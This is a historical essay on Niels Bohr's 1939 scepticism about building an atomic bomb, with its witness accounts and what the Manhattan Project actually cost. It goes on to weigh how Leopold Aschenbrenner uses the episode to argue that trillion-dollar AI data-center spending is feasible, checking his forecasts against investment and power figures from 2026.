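# Bohr's 1939 doubt about the atomic bomb and its use in arguments about AI scaling

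## What Bohr said in 1939 and how we know it

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who gave the first successful quantum account of the hydrogen atom in 1913, spent the early months of 1939 at Princeton. Physicists there were asking whether the newly discovered splitting of uranium could make a bomb. Bohr doubted it because only a rare form of uranium would work and, as the physicist Edward Teller remembered him saying, separating enough of it would require turning the United States into one huge factory. When Bohr came to Los Alamos about five years later, he joked to Teller that the country had done just that. Los Alamos was the New Mexico laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs.

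People quote the remark and the joke in arguments about AI because AI models have improved largely through scaling, which means using more computing power, data and money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and others who expect spending on a national scale see the episode as a precedent, because an eminent expert described an effort that sounded absurdly large and a government then undertook it.

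### Fission and the two forms of uranium

In fission, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus into smaller parts and releases some of the energy within (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of this in uranium at the end of 1938, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out what the evidence meant. Frisch told Bohr on 3 January 1939, four days before Bohr left for America.

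One fission yields about 200 million electron volts, a lot for a single atom but far too little to notice on a human scale. A bomb needs more than 10²⁰ times as much energy. The only known way to get it is a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split other nuclei. In the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York measured 2 to 3.5 neutrons per fission. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists and the press reacted to the discovery, gives the correct value as about 2.5. If two of the neutrons from every fission each split another nucleus, the number of fissions doubles at every step. Eighty doublings come to about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

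Leakage is one of two things that can stop the reaction. Neutrons near the surface of a lump fly out without hitting anything, and a small lump has a lot of surface for its volume. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material in which the reaction sustains itself despite the losses.

The other is time. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at high speed and slow down as they collide with other atoms. Slow neutrons are very good at splitting uranium-235, but a bomb that relied on them would fizzle because the heat would drive the atoms apart before most of them had split. Only fast neutrons act quickly enough for a large explosion.

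"The right kind" matters because natural uranium consists almost entirely of two forms, or isotopes, and only about 1 part in 140 is uranium-235. The rest is nearly all uranium-238. Both have 92 protons in the nucleus, but uranium-238 has 146 neutrons and uranium-235 has 143. An atom's chemistry depends on its electrons, whose number matches the protons, so the two isotopes react in the same way and no acid or solvent can separate them. Isotope separation therefore has to rely solely on their difference in mass, which is a little over 1 percent.

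### How Bohr's discovery produced his doubt

In January 1939 nobody knew that slow neutrons split mainly the rare form of uranium, uranium-235. Bohr worked this out in early February, after a challenge from George Placzek, a Czech physicist with a reputation for scepticism. According to an article in the review Inference, Placzek told him over breakfast on 5 February that his picture of fission must be nonsense. Uranium captured neutrons very readily at an energy of about 25 electron volts, yet fission showed no matching rise there. If the same nucleus were responsible for both, fission should have peaked at that energy too.

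Bohr had the answer by the time he had walked to his office. John Wheeler, his young collaborator at Princeton, saw him sketch it on the blackboard and explains it in *Mechanism of fission* (Wheeler, 1967). Uranium captured neutrons at 25 electron volts too strongly for the rare isotope, uranium-235, to be responsible, because the rate would have exceeded a theoretical limit that depends on the neutron's wavelength. So uranium-238 was capturing the neutrons. Since the captured neutrons caused no fission, uranium-238 did not split at that energy, and so would not split at lower energies either. The fission that slow neutrons caused therefore had to come from uranium-235.

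There was a physical reason too. Nuclei with even numbers of both protons and neutrons are more tightly bound. Uranium-235 becomes such a nucleus when it absorbs a neutron, which releases enough energy to make it wobble like a liquid drop and break. Uranium-238 gets less energy from absorbing a neutron, so it splits only if the neutron arrives with a million electron volts or more.

Bohr sent the argument to the *Physical Review* on 7 February. *The Mechanism of Nuclear Fission* (Bohr and Wheeler, 1939) gave the full theory in September. Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter on neutrons, had guessed that the isotope responsible was uranium-238, and Placzek bet Wheeler one cent against $18.36 that Bohr was wrong. The odds matched the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's. Proof came only in March 1940, when John Dunning's group at Columbia University tested a tiny sample that Alfred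 Nier had separated in Minnesota, and Placzek wired Wheeler the cent.

The finding meant that pure uranium-235 should be far more active than natural uranium, and that natural uranium would not work in a bomb. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons of intermediate speed. Fast neutrons can split it, but Atomic Archive's *Early American Work on Fission* notes that it cannot sustain a chain reaction, because it needs neutrons of higher energy than the reaction supplies. A bomb would therefore require separating uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, from the nearly identical uranium-238 that makes up almost all the rest. In early 1939 no one had done that in any useful quantity, and without a sample, no one could test whether uranium-235 would sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons.

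No one yet knew how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. When physicists debated the question in Washington in April 1939, Wendell Furry of Harvard spoke of a mass a yard in diameter, which would weigh more than seven tonnes. In 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms would be enough.

### Wheeler's version and Teller's

The private remark comes from two men who say they heard it, Wheeler and Teller, and both told it decades afterwards.

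Wheeler's earliest version cited here is in *Fission Then and Now*, an article from the early 1960s for the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He recalled that Bohr considered the scale of the enterprise "too fantastic to imagine" and thought it would demand the efforts of an entire nation. In 1967 he gave the remark as a quotation: "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." In December 1996, when he was 85, he told it again on camera in *Bohr in America*. In that version, Bohr first concedes that a bomb could be made, then says it would take a country's entire efforts.

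Teller, recorded six months earlier in the same year, remembered Bohr being blunter. In *A negative influence by Bohr and working in secret*, he recalls Bohr saying "Won't go, cannot be done", because nobody could get the material "unless you wanted to turn the whole country into a factory". Teller had long told the story this way. In an older written account, which Richard Rhodes quotes in his 1986 history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Teller wrote that Bohr insisted they would never succeed in producing nuclear energy at all.

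They also disagree about where and when the meeting took place. Teller puts it at Stanford, in California, which is very probably a mistake. Bohr was living in Princeton, and Wheeler identified the room as an office that had been Einstein's and by then belonged to the physicist Eugene Wigner.

The date is less certain because Wheeler gave two. In his 1967 article, he gave 16 April 1939 and said that Placzek, Wigner and Bohr's assistant Léon Rosenfeld were present. In the 1996 recording, he gave 16 March, two months to the day after Bohr landed, and said that those present were Wigner, Teller and perhaps Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had first thought of a neutron chain reaction. Badash and colleagues use the April date and mention in a note that Wheeler gave the March date elsewhere.

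March seems the more likely date. Teller remembers the meeting as partly a quarrel over secrecy. Szilard and others wanted to withhold their new measurements of the neutrons that fission releases, so that German physicists would not see them. Bohr took his colleagues aside one by one and told them that secrecy had never worked and that abandoning scientific openness would be dreadful. Those measurements appeared in the *Physical Review* dated 15 April, so they could no longer be withheld on the 16th. Still, Wheeler's two lists of people overlap only in part, and Bohr may have said much the same thing on two occasions.

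"It cannot be done unless you turn the country into a factory" and "it can be done, but it would take a whole country" state the same condition, but they differ in how seriously the speaker takes it. In Wheeler's version, at least as he told it in 1996, Bohr treats the condition as extreme but possible to meet. His remark is then an estimate of the effort required, which one can check against the effort the bomb actually took. In Teller's version, Bohr says the bomb can't be built and mentions the factory to show how absurd the idea is. If Bohr meant that, the Manhattan Project proved him wrong, however well he had judged the scale.

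Wheeler's own words do not settle what Bohr said. He wrote in 1967 that separating uranium-235 had seemed "preposterous" at the time, and Badash and colleagues, working from that article, report Bohr's answer as a plain "no". The "yes" appears only in the late recording. Wheeler and Teller also each kept the version of the remark that suited what he liked to add to it. Wheeler would add that the bomb in the end took three countries, Britain, Canada and the United States, which works only if Bohr had said it would take one. Teller would add the joke about the factory.

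None of the versions contains a figure for the uranium, workforce or money required, and Bohr had no basis for one without an estimate of the critical mass. So "cost estimate" overstates even Wheeler's version. At most, both witnesses support the claim that Bohr thought a bomb was physically possible but the industrial effort put it out of reach.

### What he said in public

Reports of Bohr's public statements in 1939 fit that reading. The American Physical Society met in Washington at the end of April, and the *New York Times* reported the discussion under the headline "Vision earth rocked by isotope blast". According to Badash and colleagues, Bohr insisted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 was theoretically possible and could destroy a laboratory's surroundings for many miles. The practical question was whether anyone could obtain the pure material. Lars Onsager of Yale had suggested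 using heat to separate it, and if this worked well, it might yield enough uranium-235 to wreck the whole area of New York City.

Bohr said this six weeks after the talk in Wigner's office, if the March date is right. He would not have said it if he had thought a nuclear explosion was contrary to nature, so it counts against the broadest form of Teller's recollection, in which Bohr ruled out nuclear energy altogether. Bohr could still have meant "cannot be done" as a judgement about separating the uranium isotopes.

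Bohr went home to Denmark soon afterwards. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos during the war, described Bohr's thinking in a 1964 talk, which Meade (2023) reproduces in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. He said Bohr did not expect an explosive use of fission to lie "very close at hand" because uranium-235 was "formidably hard to separate". This forecast about timing is milder than the claim in either witness's account, though Oppenheimer was not describing the Princeton conversation. At the end of 1939, Bohr spoke again about the destructive potential of fission, in a public address in Copenhagen. Badash and colleagues could not find any statement by him from that year about what such weapons would do to the world.

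### The joke at Los Alamos

Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940. Bohr stayed until the end of September 1943, when he escaped to Sweden by boat. Three weeks later a British bomber flew him to England, where James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, told him about the American plants for separating uranium. Oppenheimer wrote that the whole enterprise seemed to Bohr "completely fantastic", in the version of his lectures published by The New York Review of Books. Bohr crossed to the United States late in 1943 and went on to Los Alamos.

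On that visit or one soon after, Bohr reminded Teller of his warning that a bomb would need a factory the size of the nation, and joked, "You have done just that." The wording comes from Teller, again as quoted by Rhodes, and those who repeat the joke usually date it to 1944. Bohr was hardly surprised when he made it, since he had known about the plants since his time in England and had had weeks to think about what he had said in Princeton.

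Some retellings wrongly have Teller say this to Bohr. The mistake is understandable, because Teller, by his own account, had been ready to remind Bohr of the old prediction, but Bohr spoke first.

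## Whether Bohr misjudged the bomb, and by how much

The United States exploded atomic bombs in the summer of 1945, so if Bohr told Teller that a bomb could not be built, he was wrong. It is harder to say where he went wrong.

Bohr's own joke implies that he hardly misjudged the bomb at all. On this view, he was right about the scale, since the country did turn itself into a factory, and his only error was to assume that no country would. That was a natural assumption in 1939. When the American military first funded uranium research, in early 1940, it provided $6,000, which Badash and colleagues call a considerable sum for the time. The bomb eventually cost about 300,000 times as much.

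Ord thinks Bohr misjudged the scale. The Manhattan Project needed a lot of industry, but it used such a small part of the American economy that it was "realistically achievable".

A more forgiving view is that Bohr reasoned soundly from what anyone knew in early 1939. The cost of a uranium bomb is the amount of uranium-235 it needs multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram, and he knew neither number. On this view, other people's ideas then changed the problem. Within two years, physicists had calculated that a bomb would need kilograms rather than the tonnes people had talked about, and had found a second explosive that required no isotope separation.

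### What the project took

Ord puts American spending on the bomb, from the discovery of fission to the end of the war, at $1.83 billion, or about 0.75 percent of one year's GDP. Spending peaked in 1944 at 0.4 percent of GDP. The Congressional Research Service (2009) gives the same peak and adds that spending that year was 1 percent of federal outlays. In June 1944 the project employed a little over 125,000 people, about 0.2 percent of the workforce. Many people left because working conditions were bad, so about 500,000 worked on the project in all, still under 1 percent of the workforce. The sites covered about 0.02 percent of the country's land.

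The bomb was a small part of American spending on the war. The United States spent three times as much on tanks and nearly three times as much on clothing, and the whole bomb project cost about as much as nine days of fighting.

Bohr's remark concerned isotope separation, which took place at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Oak Ridge accounted for 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending there at $1.19 billion through the end of 1945. That included $512 million for K-25, a plant that pushed a uranium gas through porous barriers, and $478 million for Y-12, which separated the isotopes with magnets. If Oak Ridge's share of the spending was the same in the peak year as overall, it accounted for about 0.24 percent of GDP that year.

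Taken literally, "the whole country" is too high by a factor of 250 for the project and about 400 for Oak Ridge. "The entire efforts of a country" could also mean only an effort as large as the American war effort. That cost 162 times as much as the bomb, so Bohr's estimate would still have been too high by two orders of magnitude.

One defence of the joke is that money is a poor measure of the effort. Science made up only about 8 percent of the cost, but the project used between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists, and no budget could have produced many more of them during the war. Ord describes the uranium bomb as needing more money and low-skilled labour than any earlier industrial project. Bohr had reason to be impressed, but he had spoken of turning the country into a factory, and the project employed only one in five hundred American workers.

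The joke is better supported on willingness to pay, which Bohr could not have worked out from the physics. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth writes that the mood changed before Pearl Harbor, and that by December 1941 spending that "would have seemed enormous in 1940" looked like an obvious precaution.

### How the doubt spread

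Very few people heard what Bohr said in Princeton, but the published argument behind it reached every nuclear physicist. It held that slow neutrons split only the rare isotope of uranium, and several people in Britain found this reassuring.

Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, derived a general formula for the critical mass in June 1939 and wondered whether it was safe to publish. According to Badash and colleagues, he published it because he had become convinced that natural uranium would not sustain a chain reaction and that nobody was likely to separate uranium-235 in quantity.

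Winston Churchill, then a member of parliament without office, feared that Hitler might bluff the British government with talk of a secret weapon. After a briefing from his friend Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, he wrote to the Secretary of State for Air in 1939 that nobody need worry about a devastating new explosive for several years. One reason he gave was Bohr's finding that only "a minor constituent of uranium" took part in the reaction, and someone would have to extract it. He thought that even then the result might be no stronger than existing explosives. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, believed that a bomb was impossible.

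Otto Frisch, who had brought Bohr the news of fission and now also worked at Birmingham, reviewed the year's nuclear physics for the Chemical Society. Following Bohr, he wrote that the uranium-238 in natural uranium would absorb too many neutrons for a chain reaction, and he added that slow neutrons could in any case produce nothing much worse than burning gunpowder. He was glad to report this, with Nazi Germany at war.

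Frisch was right about natural uranium and slow neutrons, but he had left out fast neutrons in pure uranium-235. It is less clear how much Bohr's opinion influenced the Germans, since anyone who accepted his physics could see that separating uranium-235 would be hard. Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, recalls in *Isotope separation to isolate Uranium-235* that the Germans decided very early that separation was beyond their means.

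### From slow neutrons to fast ones

In February 1940, Frisch began to wonder whether his review was true. He had been studying methods of isotope separation and thought they might work on uranium. He took the question of pure uranium-235 to Peierls, who had the formula, and they wrote a secret memorandum for the British government.

In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) accept Bohr's argument about uranium-235 and begin by calculating the fizzle that slow neutrons would produce. A neutron takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second to slow down and then a ten-thousandth of a second to find a uranium nucleus. The number of neutrons grows as e^(t/τ), where t is time and τ is the time the number takes to multiply by e (about 2.7). With slow neutrons, τ is at least 10⁻⁴ seconds, but the heated uranium bursts its container and spreads out in about the same time.

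Fast neutrons can split nuclei without first slowing down. They travel at about 10⁹ centimetres per second and, on the two men's figures, go only 2.6 centimetres before hitting a nucleus. That makes τ about 4 × 10⁻⁹ seconds, some 25,000 times shorter than with slow neutrons. Eighty doublings take about 0.2 microseconds, compared with more than 5,000 microseconds for slow neutrons, so a large share of the uranium can split before the lump has time to expand.

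They then calculated the critical radius as 0.8 times the distance a neutron travels before causing a fission, or 2.1 centimetres. This gave a critical mass of about 600 grams at their assumed density. They suggested a bomb of about one kilogram.

Frisch and Peierls's estimate was much too low. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) gives the true critical mass of a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 as 46 kilograms, about 75 times their figure. The main error was in the fission cross-section, the effective target size of a nucleus for a neutron. Nobody had measured it for fast neutrons in uranium-235, so they guessed 10⁻²³ square centimetres, about eight times the real value. In their formula, halving the cross-section doubles the critical radius and multiplies the mass by eight. They also ignored the neutrons that nuclei scatter back into the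 lump and assumed too low a density, but those two errors partly offset the first. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, calls the result a gross underestimate but defends the guess as reasonable at the time.

Little Boy, the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, contained 64 kilograms of uranium, about 80 percent of it uranium-235. It would have worked with less than half as much if a shell had reflected neutrons back into the uranium. An error of this size would have ruined most engineering estimates, but the important question in 1940 was whether a bomb needed kilograms or tonnes of uranium. A plant can make 64 kilograms, and an aircraft can carry that much.

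Bohr's public remarks in April 1939 show that he had the idea of an explosion in pure uranium-235, so he lacked only a figure for how much would be needed. Szilard was writing of a "fast neutron bomb" by the end of March, though he expected it to be too heavy for an aeroplane. Frisch and Peierls point out that all the theoretical data were already in print, so a physicist could have calculated the figure in the summer of 1939. Bohr was better placed than most to do so, because he knew the theory of fission as well as anyone. The claim that he did the best anyone could with the evidence is therefore a little too generous.

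But hardly anyone else did the calculation either. Reed, in *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, finds that with modern data Peierls's formula gives a critical mass within about 14 percent of the standard later theory. Yet Peierls put no numbers into it in 1939, because he had no reliable ones, and he apparently did not think of pure uranium-235 until Frisch raised it. According to Ord, the American programme neglected fast neutrons in uranium-235 for two years, until the British explained the point. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) recounts that when Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist, heard about Hiroshima, he doubted that the Americans could have obtained the two tons of uranium-235 he thought necessary. On other occasions he gave figures as low as ten kilograms, so he may never have settled on an answer.

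### How much uranium would have needed a whole country

Francis Perrin, in Paris, published the first estimate of a fast-neutron critical mass in May 1939, after Bohr had spoken. Ord misidentifies the material when he reports the estimate as 44 tons of uranium-235, or 13 with a reflecting shell. Reed, in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, gives about 40 tonnes, or 12 with the shell, and says that Perrin was calculating for uranium oxide of natural composition. The estimate therefore doesn't support Bohr's doubt, because it doesn't show how much separated uranium a bomb would need.

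The closest thing to a figure for uranium-235 from that spring is Furry's ball of more than seven tonnes. Rough pre-war calculations also gave several tons. The following calculation, which Bohr did not make, illustrates what such an amount would have meant for Oak Ridge.

Suppose a bomb had needed 10 tonnes of enriched uranium instead of 64 kilograms, or about 156 times as much. If the Oak Ridge plants had been scaled up to supply bombs at the same rate, their peak cost would have risen from 0.24 percent of GDP to about 37 percent. Little Boy took about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, so each of these bombs would have taken about 1,560 tonnes, three times what the whole wartime plutonium programme needed. If Oak Ridge had stayed the same size, it could have supplied enough for a 64-kilogram bomb about every two months, and the first 10-tonne bomb would have taken 26 years.

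The assumption of proportional growth is debatable, because very large plants are often cheaper per kilogram. But even at half the cost, the effort would have taken nearly a fifth of the American economy, and "the entire efforts of a country" would have been a fair description. Bohr's sentence makes good sense if he had tonnes in mind, but there is no record that he did. He could reasonably have said that the effort might be vast, but both witnesses remember him as more certain than that.

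Ord's numbers are compatible with the more forgiving view. They give the size of Bohr's error, and his lack of an estimate for the critical mass explains most of it. Bohr's joke fits less well, because in it he treats the Manhattan Project as what he had predicted.

### Plutonium

Bohr's condition also depended on there being only one way to make a bomb. In early 1939 the periodic table ended at uranium. Physicists then worked out that uranium-238 would turn into a new element if it absorbed a neutron and decayed, and that this element ought to split as readily as uranium-235. A team under Glenn Seaborg at Berkeley isolated the element early in 1941 and confirmed that it did. They later named it plutonium.

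Plutonium had the advantage of being a different element from uranium, so a plant could dissolve the uranium from a reactor and extract the plutonium chemically. Reactors make plutonium from uranium-238, the isotope that had been the obstacle to a uranium bomb. In a 1941 memorandum that Smyth quotes, Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, saw that a reactor could make plutonium in bulk and that the material might be used in a "super bomb".

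Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, took 20 percent of the project's money. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs. But a plutonium bomb goes off too early and fizzles unless explosives crush the metal together very fast, and only a handful of experts could design that. Even so, the plutonium route came nowhere near requiring a nation's whole industry.

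Bohr's forecast would have failed even without plutonium, because the Americans also separated enough uranium-235 for a bomb, which they dropped three days before the plutonium one. He can't be blamed for not allowing for plutonium, which no one had made in 1939.

### The opposite error

The people who decided to build the bomb made a mistake of comparable size in the other direction. Frisch and Peierls had written that they could not estimate the cost but that it was "certainly not prohibitive". They proposed a plant of about 100,000 tubes, each a metre and a half long, that would produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, the plant would supply a one-kilogram bomb in ten days, but Little Boy's uranium would have taken more than a year and a half. They did warn that a larger critical size would make the task harder.

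Their memorandum led the British government to set up a panel of scientists code-named MAUD. The MAUD Committee (1941), which said it began "with more skepticism than belief", concluded that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235. It estimated that a plant making a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost about £5 million, or $20 million at the wartime rate. The American plants cost at least $870 million by Ord's count, more than 40 times as much.

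The American plants were not much bigger than the one the British planned, so a difference in size does not make that comparison unfair. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, planned in 1945 for further uranium bombs "at approximately sixty day intervals", as he wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*. At 64 kilograms of uranium a bomb, that is about a kilogram a day, the output the British planned. Ord describes the British plant as able to make ten bombs a year, but the committee's own text gives three a month. For each bomb a month of capacity, the real plants cost about 260 times the British estimate, because the plants cost more and each bomb took far more uranium than the committee expected.

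American estimates began nearly as low. In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. It put the separation plant at $50 million to $100 million and everything else at around $30 million, and called these "only the roughest estimates". A year later Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the government's wartime research, raised the figure for the whole programme to about $400 million. One reason, given in his *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942), was that the bomb size for an efficient explosion had risen from between 5 and 10 kilograms in June to 25 kilograms, which "greatly increases the cost". He allowed $10 million for a small electromagnetic plant, which he expected to grow and which became Y-12.

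The $400 million was less than a quarter of what the government had spent by the end of the war. American leaders agreed to much smaller sums and kept paying as the estimates rose, whereas Bohr's joke implies that the country knowingly accepted an enormous price. Badash and colleagues suggest that history might have gone differently if anyone had been able to predict the final cost of two billion dollars.

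## The argument that very large AI investment is feasible

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on where AI was heading. Its chapter on money and electricity, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, opens with Bohr's joke to Teller. Aschenbrenner expected a single training cluster, a large set of linked chips on which a company trains an AI model, to cost more than a trillion dollars by about 2030.

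Aschenbrenner does not comment on the joke, but it suits a chapter whose forecasts many readers would find absurd. He calls the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4 percent, "surprisingly small", and he expected AI to take many times as much, so the case for feasibility has to rest on other numbers.

### Growth, revenue and precedent

The argument starts from the computing power that companies used to train leading models, which had been growing about threefold a year. Aschenbrenner values the cluster behind OpenAI's GPT-4 at about $500 million and equates it to 10,000 H100s, Nvidia chips used as a common unit of computing power. He projects that the number of chips will grow tenfold every two years from 2022. He assumes slower growth for total AI investment worldwide, which roughly doubles every year from $150 billion in 2024.

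| | About 2026 | About 2028 | About 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment worldwide, per year | $500 billion | $2 trillion | $8 trillion |
| AI's electricity use, as a share of US output | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| Largest cluster, in H100-equivalents | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Power of that cluster | 1 gigawatt | 10 gigawatts | 100 gigawatts |
| Cost of that cluster | tens of billions | hundreds of billions | over $1 trillion |

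The electricity shares only indicate scale, because some of the data centers would be in other countries. He thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, so AGI would probably not require the scale shown in the last column.

Companies will keep buying chips only if the last order paid for itself. OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. If it kept doubling every six months, it would reach $10 billion by early 2025, and on the same curve a large technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Aschenbrenner admits that this extrapolation is naive, and it starts from two points six months apart. As a check, he calculates that if a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers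 paid $100 a month for AI, that would bring in about $140 billion a year. For revenue beyond that, he relies on AI doing a good part of the world's office work, for which employers pay tens of trillions of dollars a year.

He then uses history to show that economies have paid for buildouts on this scale. His figure for 2027, a trillion dollars a year, would be about 3 percent of American GDP. Between 1841 and 1850, private investors in British railways spent a total of about 40 percent of one year's GDP, or an average of 4 percent a year, so the railways are a fair precedent for 2027.

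The eight trillion dollars projected for 2030 is about 29 percent of the American GDP figure Aschenbrenner uses in his comparisons, some seven times the railways' yearly rate, so the railways are no precedent for it. The only examples he gives on that scale are China, which has invested more than 40 percent of its GDP for two decades, and wartime borrowing. But the Chinese figure covers all of the country's investment, and the borrowing paid for world wars. Aschenbrenner claims historical precedent only for spending a trillion dollars a year.

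### Power and chips

Aschenbrenner considers electricity the tightest limit. A 100-gigawatt cluster running continuously for a year would use 876 terawatt-hours. The United States generates about 4,250 terawatt-hours a year, so one cluster would use just over a fifth of the national output. That output had grown by barely 5 percent in a decade.

He would power the cluster with natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale, around Pennsylvania, produces about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough to run 250 gigawatts of the most efficient plants. He estimates that the cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months.

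His own figures imply somewhat more wells. At the efficiency he gives, 100 gigawatts takes 14.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, and a new well produces around 10 million, so the cluster needs 1,440 wells, or 2,400 with simpler generators. He also writes that a single rig could replace the wells as their output declined, but his numbers imply about seven. These differences don't weaken the argument much, since about 80 rigs were working in the Marcellus as recently as 2019. He thought the turbines would be harder to get than the gas, but estimated that the plants would take only about two years and $100 billion to build.

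He was less worried about chips. In 2024, AI used less than a tenth of the leading-edge output of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. By 2030, it would need four times TSMC's entire 2024 leading-edge capacity. That would require dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each. With memory and packaging, the total cost could possibly exceed a trillion dollars.

In the 2030 column, Bohr's phrase becomes nearly literal. AI would use as much electricity as the United States generates today, about 485 gigawatts on average. If the country hosted all of it, it would have to double its electricity supply in six years. The cost would be 29 percent of GDP, close to the 37 percent that a bomb needing ten tonnes of enriched uranium might have taken. Aschenbrenner describes the obstacles to building trillions of dollars of American data centers as "entirely self-made", meaning permits, utility regulation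 and climate commitments.

### Doubts in 2024 and 2025

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was reportedly trying to raise up to $7 trillion for chips and data centers, and according to Aschenbrenner, many people mocked the figure. It looks less odd beside Aschenbrenner's table, in which total AI investment since 2024 passes $7 trillion during 2029, though Altman wanted that much for one project. Aschenbrenner also cited the chip company AMD's forecast of a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027, which he took to imply more than $700 billion of total AI spending.

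The sceptics had a stronger case on electricity. In 2025, The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* said that the goal of spending a trillion dollars a year and using a fifth of American electricity "may seem laughably large", and that the country was not on trend to reach it. It cited a 2024 Goldman Sachs forecast that American power demand would grow by only about 2.4 percent a year until 2030.

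The magazine was much less doubtful about money. It estimated that Stargate, the data center project OpenAI and its partners had just announced, would cost roughly $100 billion a year, and it thought another tenfold increase was probably possible. In its view, only something as large as a depression or a government breakup of the technology companies was likely to prevent that increase.

### The forecasts in late 2026

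Spending has exceeded the figures in Aschenbrenner's table. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists companies' plans for capital spending in 2026, which covers lasting assets such as data centers and chips. Amazon plans $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Their total is up to $740 billion, compared with $413 billion in 2025 and $224 billion in 2024, according to Quartz (2026). SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, plans to spend up to another $88 billion.

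Some of the $740 billion would have been spent on ordinary business even without AI. Aschenbrenner estimated that the AI boom added $50 billion to $100 billion to big technology companies' spending in 2024. If we use the lower figure and assume that the rest of that year's total was ordinary spending that stays the same, the four companies would still have about $565 billion for AI in 2026. That is more than the $500 billion he forecast for the whole world. Several banks, including Bank of America, expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, as he did. However, four of the five companies now spend more than their operations bring in.

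Some of the money also goes to other countries. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* reports that Alphabet's plans in 2025 included $15 billion for India and about $6 billion for Germany. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that North America's share of the power in newly proposed giant data centers fell from 80 percent in 2025 to 64 percent in the first half of 2026.

Investment within the American economy is therefore a better figure to compare with the Manhattan Project. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, reports in *AI data centers* that spending on computing infrastructure reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. The 1.4 percent is three and a half times the bomb project's peak share. The increase alone, a fairer measure of the boom, is nearly twice that share.

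The largest totals in the news are harder to use. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on Bloomberg's count, puts the future commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at more than $3 trillion, with about $1.3 trillion for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. This total can't be compared with a yearly budget, because some of the contracts run for decades and it includes some of Meta's consumer hardware and payments by Alphabet and Amazon for licensed content. Still, the companies are taking on commitments quickly, and Alphabet's grew almost eightfold in a year.

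Aschenbrenner's forecast of one gigawatt and one million H100-equivalents for the largest site in 2026 was close to exact. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, could supply its computers with 1,037 megawatts in November. In June, Epoch AI expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents within weeks. However, Aschenbrenner was forecasting training clusters, and companies can divide a data center among many jobs.

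The sites under construction fall well short of his forecast for 2028. The largest that Epoch AI tracks, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts, less than a quarter of the ten he predicted. The gap in computing power is smaller, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana compared with his ten million. Companies have recently built working data centers on empty land in under two years, so a project not yet begun could still raise those figures by the end of 2028.

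The gap in power is wider because chips are improving. Aschenbrenner allowed one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, including cooling, while Hyperion's computers should need less than half of that. Since 2024 the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, almost exactly the rate he forecast, but the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months. If both trends continued, a site with 100 million H100-equivalents would arrive in the spring of 2030, as he forecast, but would draw about 18 gigawatts, or about 4 percent of American electricity, instead of 100 gigawatts. Two years of data is too little to extrapolate that far with any confidence, and Aschenbrenner expected companies to spend any savings on more chips. Still, his trillion-dollar cluster may need much less of the country's power than he thought.

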